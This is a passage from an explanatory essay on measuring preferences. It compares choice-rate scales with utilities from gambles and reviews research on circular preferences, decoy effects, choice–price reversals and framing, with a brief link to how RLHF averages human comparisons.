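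Comparing swaps also has problems. If Marta holds vouchers for soup and salad, swapping the soup for curry leaves her with curry and salad, while swapping the salad for a sandwich leaves her with soup and a sandwich. She is choosing between two pairs of meals, and she may pick soup and a sandwich because they go well together. A coin flip avoids this difficulty, since she eats only one of the dishes, but her choice then depends again on her attitude to risk. Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much a person would pay for each trade. That requires the person's ranking of amounts of money to stay the same whatever appliances they have.

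Some theorists assume less than a cardinal scale. Gerasimou models people who can say that they prefer school A to school B more strongly than they prefer school C to school D, and treats these judgments only as a ranking of intensities.

Rating scales are quicker, but they produce numbers whether or not a person's preferences have the structure the numbers imply. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* (Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues, 2022), students compared reasons for attending class in pairs and then rated each reason from 1 to 5. The ratings failed to match the ranking from the comparisons in only 3.8% of cases. But rating totals of 15, 13 and 11 for three kinds of motive could come from a student who had a clear ranking, one who considered some of the motives equally important, or one who chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

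### Numbers from choice rates

Bradley–Terry scores are cheap to collect, but they can disagree with utilities from gambles even when both methods work perfectly. Suppose Marta's choices fit the scores of 1.79 for curry, 0.69 for soup and 0 for the sandwich from the earlier example, and that her voucher choices give the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0.4. To compare the scales, set the sandwich to 0 and curry to 1 on both:

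| | From choice rates | From gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 1 |
| Soup | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Sandwich | 0 | 0 |

A coin flip between curry and the sandwich is worth 0.5 on either scale. Averaging the choice-rate scores puts the coin flip above soup, but Marta's choices between vouchers imply that she would take the soup. Her choices are consistent, because the two columns measure different things. The choice-rate scores, which are the kind RLHF averages, measure how reliably she picks one dish over another, while the voucher scores measure what risks she accepts to get a dish.

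In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) tested whether a single scale could account for people's choices and whether it matched their direct ratings. They showed 145 people 20 abstract paintings and had each person pick the one they preferred from each of the 190 possible pairs. Participants also rated every painting from −10 to 10 before and after the comparisons. The researchers excluded one person who seemed to be choosing at random. For the other 144, the choice rates differed from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.63).

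The model failed in a second experiment, where 196 people compared ten male and ten female faces (p = 0.003). A model that treated the gender of the face as a separate consideration narrowly passed (p = 0.08). Ordinary Bradley–Terry models also passed when Kattner and Gast fitted them to men's and women's choices separately. This suggests the two groups had different scales, but splitting the sample also makes a poor fit harder to detect.

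In both experiments the average ratings rose almost in a straight line with the fitted scores, which accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in ratings. Two of the three sources of cardinal numbers therefore agreed closely, at least for averages over many people. Each person saw each pair only once, so a choice rate is the share of people who chose one option over the other. People chose the most popular painting over the least popular one in 137 of 144 choices, which could happen if nearly everyone liked it slightly more. The experiment can't show whether one person's choice rates would match that person's own ratings.

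Kattner and Gast report that people liked the top painting more than 16 times as much as the bottom one. That figure comes from raising e to the power of each score. The original scores, which differ by about 2.8, predict exactly the same choices, so the choices alone can't establish that anyone likes one painting 16 times as much as another. Baccelli and Mongin make the general point that whenever differences between numbers represent a set of comparisons, ratios between their exponentials represent those comparisons equally well.

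### Strong preferences and easy comparisons

People may choose one option nearly every time because they care a great deal, or because the comparison is easy. Savage illustrated this in a letter to Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss. A boy leans slightly toward a pony over an ordinary bicycle, and slightly toward a better bicycle over the pony, but can't decide in either case. Yet he never hesitates to take the better bicycle over the ordinary one.

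Suppose he chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time and the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time. Each gap is then 0.08 in log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between the two bicycles must be 0.16, so he should choose the better one only 54% of the time. If he actually chooses it 99% of the time, the log-odds are about 4.6, nearly 30 times the predicted gap.

The boy reliably chooses the better bicycle because it does everything the ordinary one does and a little more. He may care far more about whether he gets a pony or a bicycle than about which bicycle he gets, yet he finds the first choice hard because the options are so different. Luce and Suppes admitted in 1965 that they could not fully answer the example. Raters who compare chatbot answers might likewise almost always reject a copy of an answer with a typo added, but split evenly over two answers that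 give opposite medical advice. Choice rates would then differ more for the pair where less is at stake.

Baccelli and Mongin raise a more basic doubt. Theorists developed models of random choice for people who have no stable ranking of their options or make mistakes in acting on one. It would be odd to credit such people with a precise ordering of how much they prefer one thing to another.

### Comparing two people

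Even a perfect cardinal scale for each person would not tell us how to add the scales together. Suppose the canteen must serve Marta and Ben the same dish, and their utilities from gambles are as follows:

| | Marta | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sandwich | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Curry has the higher total at first. Doubling Ben's numbers is permitted and changes none of his choices, but it gives the sandwich the higher total. Harsanyi's theorem does not solve this problem, because it shows that the observer uses a weighted sum but not what the weights should be. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and that anyone who made the comparison was adding a value judgment.

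Lengths have no special unit either, and Nebel draws this parallel between physical quantities and well-being in *Utils and Shmutils*. But two planks can be measured with the same ruler, while Marta's and Ben's choices don't give us a common scale for their utilities. A common solution is to assign 1 to each person's best option and 0 to their worst. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone whom bread makes ill could be given no more weight than someone who merely finds it dull.

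Bradley–Terry scores may seem to avoid the problem, because doubling them would change the predicted choice rates. Suppose Marta chooses curry over soup 75% of the time and Ben chooses soup over curry 90% of the time. The gaps are 1.10 and 2.20, so adding the scores favors soup. But Ben may simply be more consistent. A more general form of the model makes this explicit:

log-odds of A over B = η × (utility of A − utility of B)

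Here η is choice sharpness, or how strongly a difference in utility affects a person's choices. Only the product of η and the utility gap can be inferred from Ben's and Marta's choices, so adding their scores requires assuming that η is the same for both. If Ben's η is instead twice Marta's, their utility gaps are the same size and the total is a tie.

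## Do people's preferences run in circles?

None of these scales exists for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But one circular set of answers doesn't prove that a person has such preferences, because she may have made a mistake or changed her mind between questions. Researchers therefore ask the same questions many times. Since 1969 they have disagreed about what pattern of answers would show that preferences are circular, and much of the argument has been about answers from the same eight people.

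### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that some people's choices form circles consistently and predictably. He used five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
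| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

With each step down the list, the prize falls by 25 cents and the chance of winning it rises by about four percentage points. Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to notice.

Tversky thought some people would follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. They first compare the chances of winning and take the gamble with the better chance if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise they take the one with the bigger prize. Suppose the threshold is 2/24. A person then takes A over B and B over D, because the chances in each pair are close enough to ignore and the first gamble has the bigger prize. But the chances for A and D differ by 3/24, so she takes D over A, which completes a circle. Unlike Luce's semiorder, this rule can produce circles, because people choose by a second feature whenever the difference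 in the first is too small.

Eighteen students took Tversky's pretest, according to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). They chose three times between each pair of neighboring gambles and three times between A and E, with other gambles mixed in. Eight of them mostly took the bigger prize between neighbors and the better chance between A and E, as the rule predicts. Tversky invited only those eight back. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky concluded that five of the eight had circular preferences.

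One of the eight took the bigger prize at these rates:

| Steps apart on the list | Share of choices for the bigger prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | 15% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so the four rates in the top row imply that this person would choose A over E more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 15%.

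### A ranking that changes with the day

Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that the choices a person makes most often between each pair of options form a ranking. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a person can violate this condition without ever having a circular preference.

In one hypothetical example, a student named Jim meets his advisor three times a week and each time offers her two of three places. She picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. She explains to Jim that she picks the place closer to where she teaches that day. On Mondays her ranking is alumni center, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee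 shop, alumni center, library. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the circle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether choice rates could come from a mixture of rankings. Suppose a person always has some ranking in mind, though not always the same one. Whenever C ranks above A, either B ranks above A or C ranks above B, since otherwise the order would be A, B, C. So the share of occasions when C ranks above A can't exceed the other two shares combined. Rearranging this gives the triangle inequality:

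P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a set of choice rates exactly when every triple satisfies this inequality. Jim's advisor just satisfies it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student, Bob, has an advisor who chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. This advisor's majority choices form a ranking, but the rates violate the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Any mixture of rankings with the first two rates would put the alumni center above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

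Jim's advisor passes the triangle inequality, but no single utility function fits her choices. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for her three places are equal, so they predict an even split in every pair, although she favors one place in each pair two to one. Three utility functions, one for each teaching day, would predict all her choices. This would not work if her preferences were circular on each day.

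### The same eight people, tested again

Tversky had also used the wrong reference distribution for his statistical test. If someone's observed rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, the closest rates that satisfy it lie on the edge of the permitted region, where the standard distribution no longer applies. Iverson and Falmagne pointed this out in 1985, and their corrected test found a significant violation for only one of the eight. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

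When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to the eight, six had observed rates that broke it, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain (p = 0.01). Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. Ranyard and colleagues later repeated the significance test for weak stochastic transitivity with more accurate methods than Iverson and Falmagne had. The counts differ widely:

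| Analysis | Condition tested | People who violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | weak stochastic transitivity | 5 of 8 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | weak stochastic transitivity | 1 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | weak stochastic transitivity | 6 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, significance test | weak stochastic transitivity | 3 of 8 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | triangle inequality | 1 of 8, and 1 borderline |
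| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | triangle inequality | 3 of 8 |

The Bayesian counts are higher partly because a significance test rejects transitivity only if the data are very unlikely even under the transitive rates that fit them best. A Bayes factor averages over all the transitive rates, so it can favor circular preferences when a significance test doesn't reject transitivity. Tversky picked these eight people from 18 for their circular answers, so even six would be only a third of the original group.

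Regenwetter and colleagues also ran the experiment on 18 students without a pretest, with prizes updated to between $22.40 and $28.00. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality. The same student violated it on a second set of gambles with equal average payouts, and nobody did on a third set with gift certificates as prizes. They estimated that the test would catch about 77% of people whose choice rates were drawn at random from outside the region the inequality allows. It would probably catch a smaller share of people only slightly outside it.

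Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data together with four replications. Three of the replications had not screened participants, and the tables for those three cover 77 people. For 31 of them (40%), the Bayesian analysis favored a model in which majority choices form a circle. For 20 (26%), it favored a model with choice rates that no mixture of rankings could produce. The results differed between experiments. The analysis favored the circular model for 4 of the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues, and for 16 of the 30 people in a 2010 experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues.

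### Slips, and circles that rates can't show

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argued that choice rates can't settle the question under either condition. Suppose someone answers the same three questions in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite choices. Her choices are circular in every round, but her rates satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost identical to those of Jim's advisor, who had a ranking every day.

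Bob's advisor may also have one fixed ranking. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example with exactly his rates. A person with one fixed ranking would produce those rates of 90%, 90% and 70% if she mistakenly picked the option she ranks lower 10% of the time on two of the questions and 30% of the time on the third.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses whole patterns of answers. It assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a short session but that she sometimes makes mistakes, at a different rate for each question. The researcher asks every question twice per session. If a question's error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% makes them differ 18% of the time. The researcher can then use the error rates to estimate how often the preferences behind the answers were circular.

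Birnbaum also found evidence against Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that every answer is an independent draw. For 15 of their 18 students, answers matched less between rounds further apart, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. One student passed the triangle test (p = 0.09) but gave the same circular answers about four of the gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Independent draws from a mixture of rankings would produce that circle in at most 32% of rounds. Birnbaum cautions that this could still be a coincidence, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

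Early work with the true-and-error model found very few circular preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave people versions of Tversky's gambles. In one condition, 327 participants chose among gambles with prizes 100 times as large as his. Birnbaum reports an estimate that about 1% of them had truly circular preferences over a set of three gambles.

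He found more in 2021 with gambles that Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, had designed to produce circles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, for example:

- X: $15, $15 or $3
- Y: $10, $10 or $10
- Z: $27, $5 or $5

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the likelier winner therefore picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

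Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times over 30 short sessions within two hours. Of the 22 people he analyzed, seven had significantly circular preferences at least part of the time. Three of those seven satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly. One began with mostly transitive answers, then gave the same circular answers to every set of gambles throughout the last eight sessions. Another had circular preferences an estimated 95% of the time and was the only person whose answers always fit the rule of picking the more likely winner. But for 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was a ranking, and circular patterns made up about 14% of the estimated preferences across all participants.

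### What produces the circles

Tversky's threshold rule predicts a sudden switch from the bigger prize to the better chance. The person in the table above switched gradually, and Ranyard and colleagues fit those choices well with a straight line:

log-odds of taking the bigger prize = 2.52 − 0.98 × steps apart

This gives rates of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gambles one to four steps apart. On this account, the person always weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, but gives the chances more weight as the gap widens. Across all five experiments, the Bayesian analysis favored circular majority choices for 41 people. The gradual model fit clearly better for 31 of them and the threshold model for four. Neither fit clearly better for the other six.

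An experiment by Birnbaum and Gutierrez also counts against the threshold rule. They asked people to choose between a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) and a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25), and 95% took the first gamble. When they raised both chances to 95%, only 7% took it. Someone who compares gambles one feature at a time should choose the same way in both cases, because the two gambles in each pair have equal chances. The result is also a problem for the gradual model as a general theory of choice, although Ranyard and colleagues claim only that it describes Tversky's task. Birnbaum suspects that any real circles in that task came from an illusion, in which two slices of nearly equal size look identical, so people treat the chances as equal and otherwise choose transitively.

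A person's other choices partly predict whether their preferences run in circles. Ranyard and colleagues used pretests, or separate sets of choices by the same people, to predict who would have circular majority choices. The Bayesian analysis supported circular majority choices for 20 of the 29 people they predicted would have them, and for 5 of the other 31.

### Paintings, chocolate and reasons for going to class

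Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of artworks, pairs of chocolate brands and pairs of gambles. The researchers used options of similar value, which should make circles easier to find, and asked about each pair 15 times. Of 20 healthy people, none significantly violated the triangle inequality for art, one did for chocolate and four did for gambles.

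On other sets of options, where the researchers asked about each pair once, healthy people produced circles 5.7% of the time. Thirteen people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a brain area involved in judging value, produced them 9.9% of the time. But none of them violated the triangle inequality in any category. Their choices varied more, which alone produces extra circles. Counting circles can mislead in the same way for healthy people. One student in Regenwetter and colleagues' study produced 55 circles in 200 triples and passed their test, while the student who failed it produced only 29 with the updated Tversky gambles.

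This matters for surveys, which usually ask each question once. When Tyumeneva and colleagues had students compare reasons for attending class, 178 of 2,223 triples (8%) were circular, and 80 of the 247 students produced at least one. When the same students compared themselves, their mother and their best friend by age, height and weight, 2.6% of triples were circular, though the true order on these measures can't be. So slips alone make a few percent of triples circular, and probably more for motives, which are harder to compare. Some students also misread the options. Thirty-eight percent sorted at least one statement under a different kind of motive than the researchers intended, and those students were more likely to give circular answers or to call two motives equal.

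Some methods rule out circular preferences in advance. *Extracting preference relations from data* (De Chiusole, Stefanutti and Brancaccio, 2025) sorts people into groups with similar choices and requires each group's typical pattern to be a ranking, because a more flexible method can produce a circle from noise. If a group really did share a circular preference, this method would still assign it a ranking, and the only sign of the error would be a poor fit when the researchers tested the result on other data.

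### How common are circular preferences?

Perhaps a quarter to a third of people have circular preferences at least some of the time when the gambles are designed to produce them. Birnbaum's 7 of 22 and Ranyard and colleagues' 20 of 77 both fall in that range, even though the two teams used different gambles and statistical models. The 20 may include people who had one ranking but made uneven mistakes, and may omit people whose circles don't show up in their choice rates. Regenwetter and colleagues' 1 of 18 and the 1% estimate for larger prizes are much lower, so the figure depends heavily on the gambles and the test.

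Outside such gambles, there is little evidence for stable circles. Yu and colleagues found one violation in 40 tests on art and chocolate, about what chance would produce, so similar value alone is not enough to cause circles. Circles seem to occur only when options trade one feature against another in small steps, such as a slightly bigger prize for a slightly worse chance, and a person weighs those features differently as the gaps grow. Even then, most people have a ranking most of the time, though it may change. In Birnbaum's experiment, 14 of the 22 people changed their preferences within two hours, twice as many as ever had significantly circular preferences.

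## Does a person's ranking change with the other options or the way of asking?

The experiments on circular choices offered two options at a time and always asked which one a person would take. Someone could make no circular choices in those experiments and still rank the options differently when the menu or the question changes. Marta might take curry over soup when the canteen serves only those two, take soup once it adds a third dish, and then name a higher price for curry than for soup. A utility function gives each dish the same number every time, so it can't represent these changes.

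### Three effects of a third option

*A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) describes a choice between car A, which costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, and car B, which costs $20,000 and gets 30. Suppose half of buyers choose each car. The table shows three ways of adding a third car. The buyer shares in it are hypothetical and move in the direction each context effect predicts.

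| Third car | Effect | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,800, 34.8 mpg | similarity | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| $30,000, 40 mpg | compromise | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| $26,000, 33 mpg | attraction | 58% | 40% | 2% |

In the top row the new car is nearly a copy of A, so buyers who care about fuel economy split between the two and B keeps its half. In the middle row the new car is more extreme than A, which makes A the compromise. Itamar Simonson described this effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). In the bottom row almost nobody wants the new car, because A is cheaper and gets better mileage, though the new car still gets better mileage than B. Researchers call such an option a decoy, A its target and B the competitor.

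All three rows violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds of A over B start at 1 to 1 and change in each one. Only the bottom row violates a weaker condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can't raise the share of an existing one. As Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava explain in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), a violation of regularity is always a violation of independence, but not the other way around. The first part follows from Luce's formula, where a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and so lowers every existing share.

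Regularity also holds for people whose ranking varies from day to day, like the advisor who picked places near her classroom. On any given day, adding a new car can push A out of first place but can't move it into first place, so no mixture of rankings can produce the attraction row. A mixture can produce the similarity row if half of the buyers rank B first and the rest rank A or its near-copy first. It can also produce the compromise row, but only if a fifth of buyers rank the most expensive car first, the cheapest second and the one in between last, which seems an odd preference.

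### The original decoys

Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported an experiment that did contradict it. In the experiment, 153 business students chose between options within six categories, which were cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40.

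One car's share of choices was 44% without a decoy and 66% with one. Across all products, the decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and the target gained in 18 of 24 cases. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

The gain was about 13 points for decoys that were worse than the target on the target's weak attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40. It was only 4 points for decoys that were worse on the target's strong attribute, such as a beer for $2.20 with a rating of 50. The decoy rated 40 may work by widening the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which makes the expensive beer's 20-point advantage seem smaller. But a decoy rated 30 widened the range further and worked no better.

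These figures compare different groups of students. Results from 93 students who chose again two weeks later, without the decoys, are more relevant to one person's utility function. In 69 of their 552 pairs of answers, a student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it. In 40 pairs, the student did the opposite. About 20% of the answers therefore switched between the two main options, close to the 23% of survey respondents who change their answer to an identical question. Most of the switching was probably ordinary inconsistency, and the decoy accounted for the difference between 69 and 40. The target's share was only 3 points higher with the decoy than without it, 56% compared with 53%. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier choices.

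They also pointed out that a single scale can fail to fit choices involving a decoy even if nobody ever sees three options together. People may almost always choose the target over the decoy, yet choose the competitor half the time when it is paired with either one. Bradley–Terry scores can't fit this pattern, for the same reason they can't fit Savage's boy with the pony and the two bicycles.

### Do decoys work outside a table of numbers?

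The attraction effect was among the most popular findings in consumer research for three decades. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed that nearly all of the demonstrations described each product with two numbers. They tested whether the effect survived when people could see, taste or touch the options.

In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the riskier gamble from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. In a choice between television sets with picture quality given as a number, a decoy raised the share choosing the set it was meant to favor from 33% to 57%. When people saw sample images instead, that share fell from 53% to 35%.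 The fall did not recur in a larger sample, but the decoy's effect still differed between numbers and images.

Altogether, Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies:

| How people learned about the options | Studies with a significant attraction effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
| Numbers plus pictures, descriptions or direct experience | 2 of 5 |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 0 of 27 |

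They also failed to reproduce a famous example about magazine subscriptions. In the original, 43% of 30 MBA students chose a combined print and web subscription over a cheaper web-only one. When a print-only subscription was also offered at the combined price, 72% of 29 other students chose the combined one. The replications found no such increase. In the largest, with 2,003 people, the combined subscription's share went from 25% to 21%. That sample is weak evidence by itself, because the respondents were web users answering a question to reach a page they wanted, and 18% of those who saw the pointless print-only offer took it. But the television decoy did work on the same platform when quality was given as a number, so inattention can't explain all the failures.

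In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) independently tried to produce the attraction effect 91 times, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable effects. When they used pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that these failures were unsurprising. According to Rath and colleagues, they argued that a decoy can't be expected to work if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, fail to notice that the target beats the decoy, differ widely in which attribute they care about, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. That seems a fair defense of the effect's existence, but it also suggests that the effect has limited practical importance, since few real menus avoid all four problems. A later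 experiment by Trendl and colleagues, using choices among movies, avoided them and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

### When the difference is easy to see

The division between numbers and pictures was puzzling because researchers had reported attraction effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime molds. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that the effect depends on whether people perceive an attribute as an amount. For example, a shopper can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but doesn't see green as a larger or smaller amount than red.

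In their main experiment, nearly 1,500 people looked at a photograph of olive oil bottles and chose one. Bigger bottles cost more. Each decoy was the same size and price as one of the bottles, its target, but less full. Adding a big decoy raised the share of the big bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a small one raised the share of the small bottle from 57.5% to 80.1%. These gains are larger than most in Huber and colleagues' experiments, and the picture contained no numbers. When the options differed in qualities such as color or shape, decoys reduced the target's share instead. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group the target with its decoy, so that the bad option makes the good one less appealing. Frederick and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in a drink experiment, where adding half-strength grape Kool-Aid lowered the share of regular grape from 53% to 39%.

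Rath and colleagues found a related problem in experiments where people judge which of three shapes is largest. Suppose the target is a rectangle 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, so by the usual definition only the target matches or beats it on every attribute. But for someone judging area, the target and competitor both beat the decoy, because they each have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40. A simple model that gives each shape a point for every shape it beats therefore ties the target and competitor. The model puts the target ahead only if the competitor does not also beat the decoy.

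Other researchers had found reversed effects when they arranged such rectangles in a triangle. Rath and colleagues found no effect in either direction with that layout. The attraction effect did appear when they used star-like shapes designed so that the decoy was clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. They suspect that similar design flaws explain other failures to find the effect, possibly including the one with movies, but they tested only shapes, and their questions had a right answer.

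### Better tests and a larger experiment

Many recent experiments never offer the two main options, A and B, on their own. Some menus include a decoy for A and others a decoy for B, and researchers check whether people choose the target more often than the competitor. Katsimpokis and colleagues found that pooling choices across menus, as researchers usually do, can show an effect where there is none. Suppose someone picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, and the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on the other. The target's shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, so there is no effect. But pooling gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, only because the first menu contributes more choices.

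A reanalysis of five experiments that had tested all three effects gave each menu equal weight. The attraction effect held up in four experiments, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one. But a weak average effect can hide large differences between people. In all five experiments, people with a stronger attraction effect tended to have a stronger compromise effect and a weaker or reversed similarity effect.

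The largest recent test of the attraction effect is *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They had 2,293 people choose among everyday and expensive products, and varied the order of the options, the layout of the table and whether the attributes appeared as numbers or bar graphs. The effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor, a split of about 60 to 40.

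The effect was weaker with bar graphs, and weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It also depended on the products. It was significant in 20 of the 24 combinations for two products that Hasan and colleagues had taken from an earlier study with strong effects, but in only 11 for three products with new attribute values, even though there were more choices to analyze for those three. Published estimates may therefore be too high for products not chosen for their susceptibility to decoys.

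A 60–40 split violates independence but not necessarily regularity, because it leaves out people who chose the decoy. If regularity holds, A's share with its own decoy can't exceed its share when only A and B are available, and the same goes for B. The shares without a decoy add up to 100%, so the target's average share across the two decoy menus can't exceed 50%. In earlier experiments, decoys took about 5–10% of choices. If that was also true here, the target's average share was between 54% and 57%, so the effect seems too strong for any mixture of rankings to explain. However, this experiment used bar graphs, which are much closer to tables of numbers than to tasting a drink.

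### Choosing and pricing

A person's ranking can also depend on how the question is asked, even when the options stay the same. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 people to choose between pairs of bets with similar average payouts. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other was a long shot at a bigger prize. Later the same people put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 people, 127 (73%) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the likely winner.

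The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that this would happen if people had a reason to answer carefully. In 1979 they ran the experiment with real payments and a pricing rule that rewarded people for stating their true price. One of their pairs was:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. When people chose the likely winner in such pairs, they priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they priced the likely winner higher only 13% of the time. Without the payments, the figures were 56% and 11%, so paying people did not eliminate the reversals. Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain such a lopsided pattern.

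Suppose someone chooses the likely winner over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the likely winner at $4. If each bet is really worth its price to her, her preferences are circular: she values the long shot as much as $5, prefers $5 to $4, values $4 as much as the likely winner, and prefers the likely winner to the long shot. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether such reversals are circular by also having people choose between the bets and fixed amounts of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices. Most occurred because people priced the long shot higher than the cash they would actually take instead of it. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people give more weight to the dollar prize. The choices could then fit one consistent ranking and the prices another.

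### The same outcomes in different words

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, Tversky and Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered two programs. For one group, the first program would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program, although the outcomes were the same for both groups.

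This result has replicated well, though the effect is smaller. The Many Labs project repeated the study in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original (a standardized difference of 0.60, compared with 1.13). A difference of 0.60 is roughly what would result if 64% of people chose an option under one wording and 36% chose the same option under the other. The disease problem also produces a larger effect than the average framing study. A 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger covered 136 papers on framing and found an average effect of about 0.3.

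Showing a probability as a picture instead of a number can change people's choices. In the gamble experiment by Frederick and colleagues, when there was no decoy, 21% of participants chose the riskier gamble if the chances were shown as numbers and 34% if they were shown as shaded wheels. In an earlier version with larger prizes, the shares were 14% and 24%. Anyone measuring how people rank the two gambles would have to decide which display to use.

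### Which effects can a utility function afford to ignore?

The reversals between choosing and pricing and the effect of gain–loss wording are the most dependable of these findings. Both are large, and the reversals persisted when skeptics tried to eliminate them with monetary incentives. The attraction effect is also real. It is probably about ten percentage points when people can easily see that the target beats the decoy and the competitor doesn't, but it may be zero or slightly negative for products that people taste or recognize. On average, the evidence for compromise and similarity effects is weaker, at least in the experiments that tested all three together.

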